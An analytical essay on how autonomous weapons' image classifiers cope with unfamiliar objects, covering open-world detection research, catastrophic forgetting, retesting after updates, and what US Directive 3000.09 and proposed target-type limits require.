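Weapons that operate without a radio link may make it harder to collect images for a new class. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes the V2U, a Russian attack drone deployed in February 2025 that can reportedly find, select and strike targets without an operator. If such a drone encounters an unfamiliar vehicle while out of contact, it cannot send a picture to an analyst.

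Few timings for the later steps are public. Maven began a big push on Chinese vessels in 2023 and had still not reached satisfactory accuracy on them in 2026. That is about three years for a high-priority group of objects, though the group includes many types of ship rather than one new class.

### Labelling tools that discard the new object

Developers often use software to select images to label, a practice called active learning. The software usually picks images the model is uncertain about, because labelling those should improve the model most. Objects outside the label set also make models uncertain, so labellers can spend much of their time on things the developers never wanted to detect.

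Lyu and Beksi (2026), in *Energy-Based Open-Set Active Learning for Object Classification*, treat images of unknown objects as waste and try to remove them before labelling. One network gives every unlabelled image an energy score and discards those above a threshold as probably unknown. Another ranks the remaining images by uncertainty and energy, people label the highest-ranked ones, and the cycle repeats.

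Discarding images before labelling saves money when the class list is right, but it would keep the shelled tank from labellers who could name it. The method may also reinforce its own mistakes. In each cycle, it treats the highest-energy images as presumed unknowns, and training raises their energy further. A snow-covered tank in this group could become harder to recover with every round. A military using the method could send labellers a small random sample of the discarded images. If 1% of the discarded images showed shelled tanks, a sample of 300 would include at least one about 95% of the time.

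### Open-world detection

*Towards Open World Object Detection* describes a detector that marks unfamiliar objects "unknown". A person chooses which of these to add as new classes and supplies labelled examples, and the detector learns the new classes without being retrained from scratch. This cycle repeats for as long as the detector is in use.

The paper's own detector, ORE, starts from Faster R-CNN. Like the later UNKAD, it trains on unlabelled objects that it has provisionally marked "unknown". An extra loss pulls the features of each class together and pushes different classes apart. ORE then compares an object's energy score with two curves, one fitted to known objects and one to unknown ones. The researchers fitted the second curve using a small set of labelled unknown objects, which a developer facing a truly new vehicle would not have.

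The test starts with 20 everyday classes and adds 60 more in three groups of 20. In the first stage, ORE reduced the number of unknown objects given a known label from 13,396 to 8,234. However, the test supplies labels for the next group whether or not the detector flagged any of its members, so it does not check the link between flagging an object and learning it. It also supplies many labels at once, with 113,741 labelled training objects in the second group, or nearly 5,700 per class. Getting those labels is the hardest part of the wait for a new class, and the results describe how well a detector learns once it has them.

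*Incremental Learning in Synthetic Aperture Radar Images Using Openmax Algorithm*, a 2023 conference paper, describes a similar loop for military radar images. The loop retrains a network on the MSTAR vehicles that OpenMax marks as unknown, together with stored examples of the old classes. If nobody checks the flags, known vehicles flagged by mistake can enter the new class. Suppose 1,000 known and 100 new vehicles appear, and the system flags 5% of the known ones and 60% of the new ones. The new class then gets 110 examples, 50 of which show known vehicles.

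### Catastrophic forgetting

A network that learns new classes can lose its ability to recognise old ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Suppose developers retrain the five-class detector only on images of shelled tanks. Each correction raises the logit of the new class and, with softmax, lowers every other logit in proportion to the probability the detector assigns to that class. The logit for "truck", the class that the shelled tank most resembles, therefore falls most, and there are no labelled trucks in the training images to raise it again. If ordinary trucks stand unlabelled beside the shelled tanks, the detector also learns to treat them as background.

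The open-world paper measured how much adding the second group of 20 classes reduced performance on the original classes. Before the addition, Faster R-CNN had an average precision of 56.2 on them.

| Detector | Original 20 classes | New 20 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, trained on new classes only | 4.1 | 25.7 |
| The same, then fine-tuned on stored examples | 51.1 | 23.8 |
| ORE, also with stored examples | 52.4 | 25.6 |
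| Reference detector with access to all labels | 55.0 | 30.3 |

The remedy in the middle rows is replay, which means retraining on some stored old examples alongside the new ones. Replay needs surprisingly few old examples. ORE scored 8.7 on the original classes with no stored examples, 46.8 with at least ten objects per class, and 52.4 with 50. Storing 400 instead of 50 added less than a point.

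Other remedies penalise changes to the weights that matter most for old classes, or add new parts to the network without changing the old ones. The researchers chose replay because simple versions of it had beaten more complicated methods in earlier comparisons. Some newer radar methods lose almost no accuracy on MSTAR when classes are added in stages, but MSTAR is an easy test because its vehicles are centred and its backgrounds help reveal the class.

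A force that has kept all its labelled images can avoid most forgetting by retraining on everything. The paper assumes this is not feasible, which is true on some small devices or when nobody saved the old data. A large military programme may be able to afford a full training run, but it still needs to check the old images. If the new class is "motorcycle", thousands of them may contain unlabelled motorcycles, which training would treat as background.

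### What a retest has to cover

An average over all classes can hide a large drop in one of them. In another experiment from the open-world paper, a detector trained on 19 classes learned a twentieth, television sets. Under ORE, the average precision on the first 19 fell only from 70.9 to 69.4, but the score for aeroplanes fell from 77.8 to 67.3 and the score for birds from 69.3 to 60.0, while the score for buses rose from 74.5 to 81.1. The two detectors were not trained identically, so the new class may not explain all of these changes. Even so, an air-defence unit would want to know about the drop for aeroplanes before it installed the update.

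Adding a class can also make the software miss objects it used to find, even when the network has forgotten nothing. Suppose a flat-sided truck has the logits from the earlier example, where "truck" has a logit of 5 and a share of 0.908. The new class "shelled tank" also gets a logit of 5. Each of the two classes now has a share of 0.476, which is below the threshold of 0.5, so the software no longer reports the truck.

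Small test sets will miss many such changes. If a detector finds 90 of 100 trucks before an update and 85 of another 100 afterwards, the standard error of the difference is nearly five points, so the drop could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 trucks in each test, the standard error is about 1.5 points. Running both versions on the same images makes the comparison more precise and shows which trucks the new version no longer finds.

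Rejection has to be tested separately, because a system can label more unknown objects as known ones while its precision on the original classes holds steady. When the researchers increased the number of objects ORE stores per class from 50 to 100, precision on the original classes barely changed, at 52.3, but the number of unknown objects given a known label rose from 7,772 to 11,065. Once an object has been added as a class, it can no longer serve as an unknown in this test, so developers also have to keep finding new unknowns.

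### What US Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American policy on such testing is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, and semi-autonomous weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected. It also covers software that identifies targets for an operator when that software is part of a weapon system. The directive excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons, which probably leaves out much of the software used to analyse imagery.

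Several of its requirements bear on unfamiliar objects:

- Tests must show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt and take countermeasures. They must include an analysis of unanticipated behaviour.
- A weapon that cannot complete an attack in line with the commander's intentions must stop or ask the operator for further input.
- Tests must confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram AI on new data. Before an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval enters service, reviewers must verify that this is fast enough to correct unintended behaviour in time. The directive gives no number of days.
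- After the initial operational tests, changes to the system must undergo further testing to make sure that critical safety features still work. The service that owns the weapon must also monitor whether changes in its surroundings call for new tests.

An approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its intended targets change enough to fall outside the earlier approval. Adding "shelled tank" to the label set of a weapon approved for use against tanks probably would not require one, but adding "person" almost certainly would. The review takes place before formal development and again before fielding, which adds to the delay, although the deputy defence secretary can waive it when there is an urgent military need.

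None of these provisions requires testing on objects outside the class list or disclosing the list. A tester could meet the directive's wording with new weather, jamming and camouflage while using only listed vehicles, although a realistic test against an adaptive opponent ought to include unfamiliar ones. The directive's definition of failure also covers decoys and unanticipated battlefield situations. The directive separately requires technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit. This requirement might let a commander see the class list, but it gives the public no access.

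These rules may change. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update of the directive by 3 September and a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* says this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle. It also argues for treating the whole chain of software from detection to attack as a weapon system, which could bring more target-recognition software under the testing rules. The revision could also loosen those rules. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that an earlier Pentagon order had already implied a reassessment of existing restraints.

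### Limits on types of target

Directive 3000.09 requires the operator of a semi-autonomous weapon to select individual targets or a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks. Its glossary says that neither a general class nor a particular model of tank counts as a specific target group, so a weapon that attacks anything its detector labels "T-72" is autonomous under the directive. Just Security suggests that "any armored vehicle" may be too broad to qualify and calls for clarification from the Pentagon, but the directive is clearer than this criticism implies.

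In the article's other example, which is harder to settle, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks seen 20 minutes earlier, but the formation scatters before the drones arrive. A detector can recognise the tanks in the area, but the label "tank" does not show which of them belonged to the formation.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade. The UN's New Agenda for Peace called for a binding agreement by 2026, but Just Security reports that as of July that year the talks had not met their main goals, partly because states disagree about definitions. One idea in the talks is to limit the types of target these weapons may attack. Outside the talks, Moyes had earlier proposed a ban on targeting people, and SIPRI's experts had preferred limiting targets to objects that are military by nature.

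For a weapon that relies on a classifier, such a limit would restrict which labels can lead to an attack, but not which objects receive those labels. Suppose a rule allows attacks only on tanks, and an area contains 200 tanks and 2,000 tractors. If the detector labels 90% of the tanks and 1% of the tractors as tanks, it will mark 180 tanks and 20 tractors as targets, so one target in ten will be a tractor.

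Adding a "tractor" class might cut the error to 0.1%, or two tractors. So a short list of permitted targets may work best with a long list of classes, most of which never lead to an attack. To check compliance, an inspector would need both lists and test results for objects on neither.
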